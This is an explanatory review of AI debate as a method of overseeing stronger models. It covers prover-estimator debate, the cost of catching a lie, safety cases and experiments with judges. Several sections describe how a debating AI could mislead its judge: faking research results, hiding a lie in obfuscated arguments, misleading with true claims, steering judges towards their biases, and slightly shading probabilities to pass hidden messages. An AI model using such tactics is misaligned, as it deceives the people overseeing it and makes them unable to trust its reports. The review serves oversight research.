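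Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that Alice both writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue. If people tend to believe claims that sound positive, she can steer the debate towards a sub-claim they will misjudge. Bob could predict people's biased answers and use those as his estimates, but the answers may contradict each other, and then he loses either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and suggested looking for protocols that are robust to some kinds of bias.

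### An attempt to train models this way

Guan and Hou tried to train small models to follow this protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice had to defend a proposed answer by breaking it into sub-claims, and Bob gave each sub-claim a probability. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

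Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Bob learned directly from the judge's answers, through a penalty equal to the squared difference between his probability and the truth. Alice learned by reinforcement, with an added penalty for moving far from the original model. Bob was updated in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, as recommended in the leader-and-follower theory.

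Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, his estimates were all close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and she hardly changed from the original model. Guan and Hou concluded that a version of Alice that never learned would have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to run 120 iterations.

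Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They say the failures reinforced each other. Alice's irrelevant sub-claims made the judge's answers unreliable, so Bob learned little from those answers. Without sensible estimates from Bob, Alice got almost no useful signal about which arguments were good.

That is a plausible account of what happened, but the experiment doesn't show that the mismatch is fundamental. Alice was updated once every five iterations, so she had at most 20 updates in the main run, too few to say much about what training can achieve. The models were also very small for the task. Guan and Hou list this as a limitation, though they argue that scale was not the main cause. On the other hand, Bob received the judge's answers on individual sub-claims, an advantage he doesn't have in the theory, and he still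 didn't learn to estimate well. The theory assumes that a model can state sensible probabilities for whatever sub-claims its opponent writes, and this alone may be hard to learn.

They recommend building the system in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the judge is reliable and the sub-claims make sense, then train Bob separately until his estimates are good, and only then train the two against each other.

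### How a safety case depends on stability

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute show what would follow for safety if the protocol worked. In 2025 they sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and then delivers a paper. The developers accept the paper only if it passes repeated debates.

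The sketch has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use; and a few errors are not enough to cause a disaster.

The second claim includes a stability assumption. Like Irving, Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a less laborious substitute for having people judge the end of every possible line of argument, and they assume that this full procedure would give correct answers. But real training only approximates the best way of playing, so the agent's answers will match those of a slightly altered version of the full procedure. Those answers can be trusted only if the procedure is stable, meaning that slight alterations don't change its outcome. Buhl and colleagues left the place for evidence of stability blank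 in their sketch because they did not yet know how to support the assumption.

They argue that a failure of stability would make the system less useful but no less safe, because the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question. That is true as long as developers leave unstable arguments alone. If developers use majority votes to make an argument stable, the revised *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that safety depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. The protocol does not check this. For example, nine studies that rely on the same faulty data set may look like strong evidence and all be wrong.

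Cross-examination catches a liar who changes the meaning of a word, as in the iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues warn in their sketch that prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two. The 2026 revision takes a small step in this direction. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence that the person checks. This ties Alice to a single body of evidence, but the intermediate sub-claims have no such safeguard.

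The February 2026 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how little of a debate the judge has to read again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscation. In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed two of the weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Under their rules, the guarantee applies to each question separately, and Bob has one honest strategy that works against any Alice. Their protocol covers the same stable arguments as the original, and the number of debates needed to catch a lie depends on how stable the argument is.

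## How does the fragility of an argument set the price of catching a lie?

An argument is fragile if a small mistake can overturn its conclusion. In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol that measures fragility with a number, ρ, and uses it to work out how many debates it takes to catch a lie. If Alice's argument has *d* levels of sub-claims, roughly ρᵈ debates are enough, even if Bob can't tell which of her sub-claims are false. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to human judgment and can't examine how that judgment works.

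### A vote among 99 papers

The debate has five rules:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says whether each one is true.
2. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, combines her answers. If the result differs from her answer to the question, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it is above a fixed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with weights that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
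5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says 66 of them meet both conditions. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false claim. He ignores the other 33 papers because lying about those would only have weakened her case.

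If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one false answer is enough to create a false majority. A single draw finds it only once in 50 times, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain. The same calculation works for any number of papers:

| Papers that Alice says support her | False answers a lie requires | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
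| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 4,800 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | about 110 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 30 |

The last column shows roughly how many debates Bob needs if the argument has five equally fragile levels. Small differences in the strength of the evidence make very large differences in that number.

An argument in which all *n* parts must hold has ρ = *n*, the highest possible value. With 99 parts, ρ is 99, although the argument is no longer than the vote. However, ρ also depends on which answers Alice gives. If she says that the argument fails because part 37 is false, Bob only has to check part 37, and ρ is 1. Checking a claim that an argument contains a particular flaw therefore takes much less work than checking a claim that it contains none.

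### How Bob calculates ρ

The number ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive set *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. For each sub-claim, the weights of all the sensitive sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

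ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*), where for every sub-claim *i*, the sum of *w*(*B*) over the sensitive sets *B* containing *i* is at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under limits that are themselves sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same solution. As *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains, the dual here puts the weights on the sub-claims instead of the sets. Each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, and the weights within every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is again ρ:

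ρ = min Σ *t*(*i*), where for every sensitive set *B*, the sum of *t*(*i*) over the sub-claims *i* in *B* is at least 1.

The first program describes how well a liar can hide, and the second describes how well Bob can search. For example, suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three laboratories found an effect in them. Alice says the data are genuine and all three laboratories found an effect. She could be wrong about the drug because the data are fake or because any two of the laboratories found nothing.

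In the first program, the data get a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of laboratories gets ½, for a total of 2.5. Each laboratory belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to exactly 1. In the second program, the data get a weight of 1 and each laboratory gets ½, which also comes to 2.5. Bob divides the second program's weights by 2.5, so he picks the data 40% of the time and each laboratory 20% of the time. He has a 40% chance of finding the lie whether the data are fake or two laboratories found nothing. If he picked all four sub-claims equally often, he would find fake data only 25% of the time.

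Computer scientists studied this number before anyone applied it to debate. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Scott Aaronson described a similar random search, where a verifier compares randomly chosen entries of an input with a reference copy and rejects the input at the first difference. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) recount in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that the number of comparisons needed equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. The older measure, block sensitivity, counts only sensitive sets that do not overlap. It is 2 in the drug example, because any two pairs of laboratories share a laboratory. The difference between the two measures can be much larger. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) constructs functions for which fractional block sensitivity grows like block sensitivity to the power 1.5.

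*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that an argument meets the protocol's stability condition, called ρ-stability, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

### Why a lie loses at least once in ρᵈ debates

Suppose Alice's answer to the original question is false. Some of her answers to the sub-claims must then be false too, because the agreed rule gives the right result when all the answers are right. Correcting all of these false answers would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive set. Bob's weights within this set add up to at least 1, and all his weights add up to at most ρ, so he draws one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

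If he does, Alice has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the chance that she is still defending something false is at least 1/ρ multiplied by itself *d* times. The person who judges the last sub-claim then rejects it, so

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

If Alice breaks a rule during the debate, she only loses sooner. The bound holds for each debate separately, so it still applies if she tells a different story each time the debate is repeated. Unlike cross-examination, the protocol doesn't depend on catching her in a contradiction between debates.

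With ρ = 4 and five levels, if Alice lies, she loses at least one debate in 4⁵ = 1,024 on average. Bob has about a 63% chance of catching her at least once in 1,024 debates and a 99% chance in about 4,700, and each debate uses one human judgment. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree ends in 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could settle the question with a single human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree. Under the new protocol, Alice gives 99 answers at each of five levels, or about 2.3 million answers in 4,700 debates.

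Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not know whether they are true. For a majority vote, a short computer program could do this. An obfuscated argument is therefore no longer a problem for him, since he doesn't have to locate the flaw. Other rules may be harder to analyse, because *q* sub-claims can have almost 2*ᑫ* sensitive sets, too many to list unless *q* is small. If Bob does recognise a false sub-claim, he could do much better by choosing it than by drawing one at random. Letting him choose would not endanger an honest Alice, who can defend every sub-claim.

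The theorem treats human judgment as correct by definition, which matters a lot when lies are exposed so rarely. Suppose people judge the last sub-claim wrongly 1% of the time. In 4,700 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 47, while a liar who loses only as often as the theorem guarantees would lose about 52. The judge could hardly tell them apart. For the protocol to work, people's error rate on the final claims has to be well below 1/ρᵈ. Having several people answer each question might achieve this.

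### Honesty as the best policy on each question

An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument wins every debate, whatever Bob does. She answers correctly at every level, so her argument passes both checks and the person agrees with her at the end. An honest Bob has one strategy that works against any false claim, and with enough repetitions he wins almost every time. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both, a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate gives.

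The advantage of honesty may still be very small in a single debate. With the numbers above, a liar could win 1,023 debates out of 1,024, while an honest debater wins all of them. A model that learns from one debate per question would rarely be penalized for lying. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that its own protocol also needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful training signal. Developers could repeat each debate many times or make the penalty for losing far larger than the reward for winning, but a large penalty would also make every mistake by a human judge more harmful to honest debaters.

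Honesty is also dominant only when Alice has a robust argument for the truth. Suppose the limit on ρ is 4 and exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The assumption is justified, but if Alice says that 50 papers support it, she loses immediately. If she says 66, her argument passes the check. Sixteen of her answers are then false, so in a one-level debate Bob catches her 24% of the time and she wins the other 76%. So she does better in a single debate by exaggerating the evidence for a true conclusion. If she has to win 17 debates in a row, her chance of never being caught falls below 1%, but then she can't establish the true conclusion.

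The developers could raise the limit to 50 so that she can make the honest argument. Li and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off between accepting fragile arguments and reducing the computation needed to verify them. For an argument with one level, the number of debates needed would rise from about four to 50. With five levels, it would rise from about a thousand to more than 300 million. If only one of the five levels were this fragile, the developers could set a separate limit for it, and the same proof would give 50 × 4⁴ = 12,800 debates.

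### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues proved that if human judgment is treated as an oracle, any protocol, however clever, needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ to settle a fragile argument reliably.

To see why, suppose Bob and the judge may ask *m* questions about the final claims. A liar would want to hide the lie in a sensitive set that they rarely ask about, and such a set always exists. If the liar picks a sensitive set with probability proportional to its weight in the first linear program, each sub-claim belongs to the chosen set at most 1/ρ of the time. On average, then, at most 1/ρ of the questions fall in the chosen set, so at least one sensitive set receives no more than that share. Repeating this at every level leaves a set of final claims that receives at most 1/ρᵈ of the questions.

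Suppose instead that people would answer differently on exactly those claims. The conclusion would be reversed, but Bob and the judge would have at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of noticing. To be right at least 90% of the time in both situations, they need at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 820 questions. According to Li and colleagues, the same growth rate follows from an earlier theory of how such measures combine, which Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan developed in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

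This bound counts both Bob's predictions of human answers and the questions that real people answer. It doesn't contradict the result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge may need to read only about 20 bits of a debate, because they count only what the judge reads, while Li and colleagues also count Bob's search for the flaw.

The proof also takes Alice's argument as given. If she can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, catching a lie takes fewer human answers. The proof also assumes that each final claim depends on a different question. If 99 parts of an argument all depended on the same question, people would only have to answer it once.

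### Which real arguments are robust?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts that ρ will be small in empirical science and legal arguments, where a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It treats a small ρ as a natural requirement, since an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments should be distrusted. But the table of papers shows that ρ is small only if the evidence clearly favours one side. When a literature is split 50 to 49, the argument is as fragile as a chain of 50 steps, and people may need the most help with such closely divided questions.

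A low ρ also protects only against errors in the sub-claims, not against a bad rule for combining them. If journals rarely publish negative results, most published papers may support a false assumption. Alice could then truthfully report that a large majority of papers support it, and no amount of checking individual papers would reveal the problem.

Mathematical proofs seem to be the clearest case of fragile arguments. Splitting a proof into two halves gives a seemingly robust ρ = 2, but a proof of a million steps needs about 20 levels of splitting, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so Bob would do just as well to check every step. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, calculate that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

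Viteri and DeDeo argue that real proofs are networks in which many paths connect the same claims, rather than simple chains. If two independent chains of 100 steps lead to the same result and each has about a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only about 1%. They examined 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and four human works, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and found a network structure in all of them. They then modelled how strongly a reader would believe each claim, given the claims it rests on and the claims that rest on it. Even with an error rate of 1% per inference, the modelled confidence in the final result was above 90% in all 52 cases.

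This doesn't show that the proofs have a low ρ. The model measures belief, and Viteri and DeDeo note that such a model can also describe belief in something false. Some of the confidence in each step comes from confidence in the theorem, which doesn't help in a debate about whether the theorem is true. However, ρᵈ may overstate the work needed to catch a lie, because Viteri and DeDeo found that some claims in their networks support hundreds of times more later claims than average. A tree of sub-claims would list such a claim repeatedly, but people need to check it only once.

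Mathematicians also manage to rely on proofs that contain mistakes. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that published proofs often have errors and so couldn't be formalised exactly as written, but that mathematicians could probably make the arguments of any widely accepted proof explicit enough for some formal system. If so, an expert's understanding of why a theorem is true may be more robust than the written proof, but a debate can only use that understanding if Alice can turn it into sub-claims.

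Mathematical steps may not need debate at all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring mathematical sub-claims to come with proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, and keeping debate for less precise sub-claims. Lean checks every step mechanically, so a proof's fragility no longer matters. But this works only for claims that someone can state formally, which leaves out other arguments that may be just as fragile, such as a long contract or a plan that depends on people's reactions.

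Software can belong to either group, depending on the claim. Alice can use many tests, none of which is decisive alone, to support the claim that a program usually does what its users want. But a single input can refute the claim that no input makes the program leak a password. Tests provide little protection if Alice has hidden a flaw that appears only on one unusual input. Many safety claims are also claims that something never happens.

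### What might escape the bound

Alice could make some fragile arguments more robust by adding evidence. Asking several people the same question, as Chen and colleagues suggest, protects against occasional errors of judgment. It doesn't help if a step is false, since everyone would judge it false and the argument would still fail.

If a whole computation is robust, the number of checks need not grow with its depth. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, Alice writes down every question to a person and the answer, then sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the complete list, so she can't change an answer later without being noticed. She proves that the answers on the list lead to her conclusion, and the judge has people check a few entries at random. This is consistent with the lower bound, because ρ is low for an argument that is robust as a whole. But Alice has to carry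 out the entire computation, and everyone has to know its exact form in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Li and colleagues see two ways a protocol might accept fragile arguments with less work. One is to use some knowledge of how human judgment works. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE uses this kind of knowledge about ordinary computations, but they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a program. Weaker assumptions might be enough, for instance that a mistake in one place usually shows up elsewhere.

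The other option is to use the debaters' abilities and limits. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, including ones that no real system could compute, and Bob gets no benefit from being as capable as she is. In practice, he may understand a proof well enough to go straight to a bad step, as Barnes argued about the primality test. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could use this ability or the limits on Alice's computing power, but they do not propose one.

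## Can a debater mislead without saying anything false?

The protocols described so far catch a liar by leading the debate to a false statement. But a debater can mislead the judge using only true claims that seem to support a wrong answer. A debater can also defend the right answer with evidence chosen to mislead the judge about something outside the debate. Neither tactic commits the debater to a false claim or necessarily makes losing more likely.

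### True claims that add up to a false answer

In OpenAI's physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that liars often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims about the parts. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, because there are four up to 10 and five from 7 to 20. Both counts are right (2, 3, 5 and 7, then 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but both include 7, so the real total is eight. If the rules make Bob dispute one of the two counts, he has to attack a true statement.

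Barnes and Christiano call these misleading implications. They address them by adding a question to every round: which answer is better, given what both sides have just claimed? Bob can continue the debate on that question, and the judge then only has to notice that Alice counted 7 twice.

The debaters argued about which of two answers was better, not about whether a claim was true, because it can be hard to say whether a claim is false or just misleading. For example, it is unclear which of these describes "the King of France is bald", since France has no king. But "France has no king" is clearly the better answer to a question about his hair.

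The added question helps less when the gap between the claims and the answer is hard to see. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a framework the liar had set, so the team had both sides present their own arguments at the same time before criticising each other's. This gives the judge another way to look at the problem but may also require weighing two whole arguments, which the team had wanted to avoid.

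Judges can also find it hard to tell how much several true claims prove together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could combine correct research results into an overconfident assessment of an AI system's safety. If a debater lists ten results that share an untested assumption, the judge may treat them as independent even though the debater never said they were. According to the paper, existing debate protocols have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

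### Winning honestly while conveying something else

The added question covers only the answer under debate. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this in several ways, and she picks the evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew. Bob can't win by objecting, because the bridge is unsafe.

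The example comes from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, which Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of the Australian research agency CSIRO published in September 2026. They give each debater two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is what the rules reward, such as winning. The latent objective, Ψ, is anything else the debater pursues through the debate. Among the strategies that keep its expected task performance above a set threshold, the debater chooses the one that maximises

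Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. If many arguments win about equally often, the debater can use whichever of them serves the latent objective best.

Even an ordinary correct answer can reveal extra information. Suppose a debater has to find one of four marked entries in a long list. Either three are in the first half and one is in the second, or the reverse. A debater who searches at random names an entry from the second half 25% of the time in the first case and 75% of the time in the second, so the answer is a clue to where the other marked entries are. The debater can also send a message on purpose by searching one half slightly more often, and every answer will still be correct.

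Holland and colleagues then analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each uncertain step and Bob can ask the judge to check one. Alice tries to convey a yes or a no on an unrelated matter by adding a small amount Δ to every probability for yes and subtracting it for no. The judge has to tolerate small errors because everyone estimates these probabilities from samples. When the conclusion is not very sensitive to such errors (*K* = 1), the judge accepts any probability within 1/600 of its own estimate.

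In that case, if Δ is below 1/2,400, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the full computation supports her. Meanwhile, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about her message, measured in bits, and *T* is the number of steps.

For example, suppose the honest probability is 50% at every step and Δ is 1/3,000. A single step reveals almost nothing about Alice's message. Over a million steps, she shifts the expected number of yes outcomes up or down by 333, while the actual number typically varies by about 500 by chance. Someone who counts the outcomes can guess her message correctly about 75% of the time. After nine million steps, her shift is 3,000, the typical chance variation is 1,500, and the guess is right about 98% of the time.

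Cross-examination does not expose this shading, because copies of Alice that pursue the same latent objective would all shade their answers in the same direction and so would not contradict each other. Alice does have to keep the shading small, because she almost always loses once Δ clearly exceeds 1/300, the error at which Bob objects.

These theorems concern how much information a transcript reveals about a hidden fact, whether or not the judge notices that information or interprets it correctly. They therefore show that a debater can send a message, but not that the message would deceive the judge. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how far a debate moves the judge towards a chosen belief, but they prove nothing about this. They cite *Lying with Truths* (2026) by Hu and colleagues as evidence that language models can manipulate beliefs without making directly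 false claims.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge a run of *W* steps at once. Honest sampling errors fall on both sides and partly cancel out, but Alice's bias always points the same way and adds up, so Bob can expose a bias about √*W* times smaller than he could by challenging one step. Under this rule, Alice still wins at least 60% of debates about true claims if she adds no bias, but less than 1% if her bias is above the new limit.

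The judge has to do the extra work. With *W* = 10,000 and *K* = 1, the limit drops to one part in 15,000, but the published constants would require about 600 billion human answers if every step were a matter of human judgement. Alice might also evade the check by alternating the direction of her bias in a pattern that her intended reader knows, so that the bias cancels out in Bob's total. Holland and colleagues say only that the check limits the strategy they studied.

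### When rivals bring out the whole truth

Economists have long studied what people disclose when others can check their statements but can't force them to tell everything. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition brings out all the relevant information. Sometimes a single party will reveal it without competition. Suppose a buyer knows that a car dealer has tested the brakes. If the dealer doesn't share the result, the buyer can assume it was bad, so a dealer with a decent result will show it.

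This works only if the buyer knows about the test and is suspicious of silence. Otherwise, the buyer may need a rival dealer to mention the brakes. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of knowledge and suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. But competition does not generally protect someone who is naive or badly informed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, at least one informed party must want it known.

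AI debate meets this condition for the answer under debate if both debaters know the relevant facts, because any fact that hurts one side helps the other. It doesn't meet the condition for the maintenance crew, since neither debater gains by clearing them. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also share the latent objective. These results also assume that nobody can lie, but Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport information at a reasonable cost.

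Even without lies, a judge with little time may hear too few facts to decide correctly. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, the right answer is the one that at least three of five equally important facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. The debaters can't lie, and they can reveal only facts that help their own side. The judge hears two facts in total. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to a wrong decision:

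| Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| Each debater shows one fact at the same time, best rule | 5 on average |
| One debater shows two facts, best rule | 4 |
| One debater shows a fact and the other replies with one, best rule | 3 |
| One debater claims three facts and the other may disprove one | 0 |

The first rule fails whenever the debater has exactly two favourable facts, which happens in ten of the combinations. The judge can do better by accepting a pair of facts only if both are among the first three or both are the last two. A debater with three favourable facts always has such a pair, while a debater with two has one only in four of the ten combinations.

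Taking turns reduces the mistakes to three, but only if the judge finds some replies more convincing than others, even though all the facts count equally. People seem to judge replies this way anyway. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how they would answer an opponent who had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students could cite improvements in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take any other reply as an admission that Manila supports the opponent.

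Unlike the others, the last rule lets a debater make false claims. If Alice has only one or two favourable facts, at least one of her three claims is false, and Bob can disprove it. The judge has to check only one fact and never decides wrongly. This supports the basic design of AI debate, in which Bob picks out a single false sub-claim. However, the rule requires everyone to agree in advance on which five facts matter, and Bob to know all of them. On an open question, Alice can leave out a sixth fact that nobody has listed.

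### Steering towards questions people get wrong

Debate rules also don't penalize a false statement that people reliably believe, and asking more people doesn't help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Charlie Steiner noted that in prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, can steer towards the sub-claims that people will misjudge. She may learn to do this without planning to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that training will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

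In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule people's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that share. If Alice relies on a mistake people make, Bob can correct it. But he can also replace correct answers with false ones, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives whichever answers he changes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument.

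Bob can't list every question he would overrule, because there would be far too many. Irving therefore uses a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The system saves this copy, called Cliff, after the debaters receive the main question. Each time the debate would consult a person, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may replace the person's answer. The judge also tests Cliff on randomly chosen questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff can't adapt his decisions to later events in the debate, but he has to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

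The rule also depends on which questions ε refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter but wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters steer them towards. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Dai also worried that the answers relevant to any one debate are such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob might overrule them all. For instance, questions about a single bridge make up far less than 1% of all the questions people might be asked. An honest Alice could then lose the debate no matter how much evidence she had about the bridge.

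Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the highest value that still allows useful work, and people's real error rate may be higher.

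## When the judge is weaker than the debaters, does the truthful side win?

Researchers usually test debate with questions whose answers they already know and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. The truthful side wins more often than the liar in most of these experiments. But many judges would have picked the right answer without a debate, so these wins don't show that debate helped. Debate has helped most when the debaters could show judges evidence the judges couldn't otherwise see, or errors they would have missed. The debaters described here followed instructions and were not trained with reinforcement learning on the results of debates.

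### Accuracy and the advantage of telling the truth

The judge's accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer. The truthful side's advantage is how much more a debater gains by defending the right answer than a wrong one. When two equally strong debaters take opposite sides, accuracy and advantage rise and fall together, because the judge is right exactly when the truthful side wins.

When only one AI speaks, a judge can be accurate without rewarding honesty. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate. But a lie would have earned the model just as much as the truth, so training on this judge's verdicts would not discourage lying.

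Most studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually tell the consultant to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. This setup imitates a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which the rater can't tell true outputs from false ones. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. It is harder for debate to improve on the answer the judge would have given alone.

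Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the advantage of truth as how much more reward an AI gets for arguing the right answer than the wrong one. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters, some of which had calculators. Out of a maximum of 2, the advantage was about 1.4 in debate and only about 0.3 in consultancy. But simply rewarding the AI for agreeing with the answer the judge reached alone gave an advantage of 1.24, so most of the reward for honesty came from what the judge could work out without help. Letting the judge ask questions seemed to reduce the advantage, since a single one-sided argument without questions scored 1.23, far more than consultancy.

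### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used for training. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write one or two rounds of arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these arguments did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

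*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the story, but the debaters could quote short passages, which the website marked as genuine. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The liar therefore lost 84% of debates, whereas lying consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Lying also seems to have been more work, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. The website held back each speech until both were ready so that the delay wouldn't reveal who was lying.

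When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less evidence than people did and often repeated quotes. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round, before anyone could reply to a lie.

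Stronger models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. For these results, the debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Models also won more often when they defended the right answer.

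Much of this success depends on the genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Kenton and colleagues later found that even weak judges did best when they could read the text themselves. The hidden-text experiments therefore show that debaters can pick out the relevant evidence for a judge, but they are a weaker test of whether debaters can help a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too hard.

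### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested this with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Most of the sets involved no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strength judged 128 questions from each set. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task.

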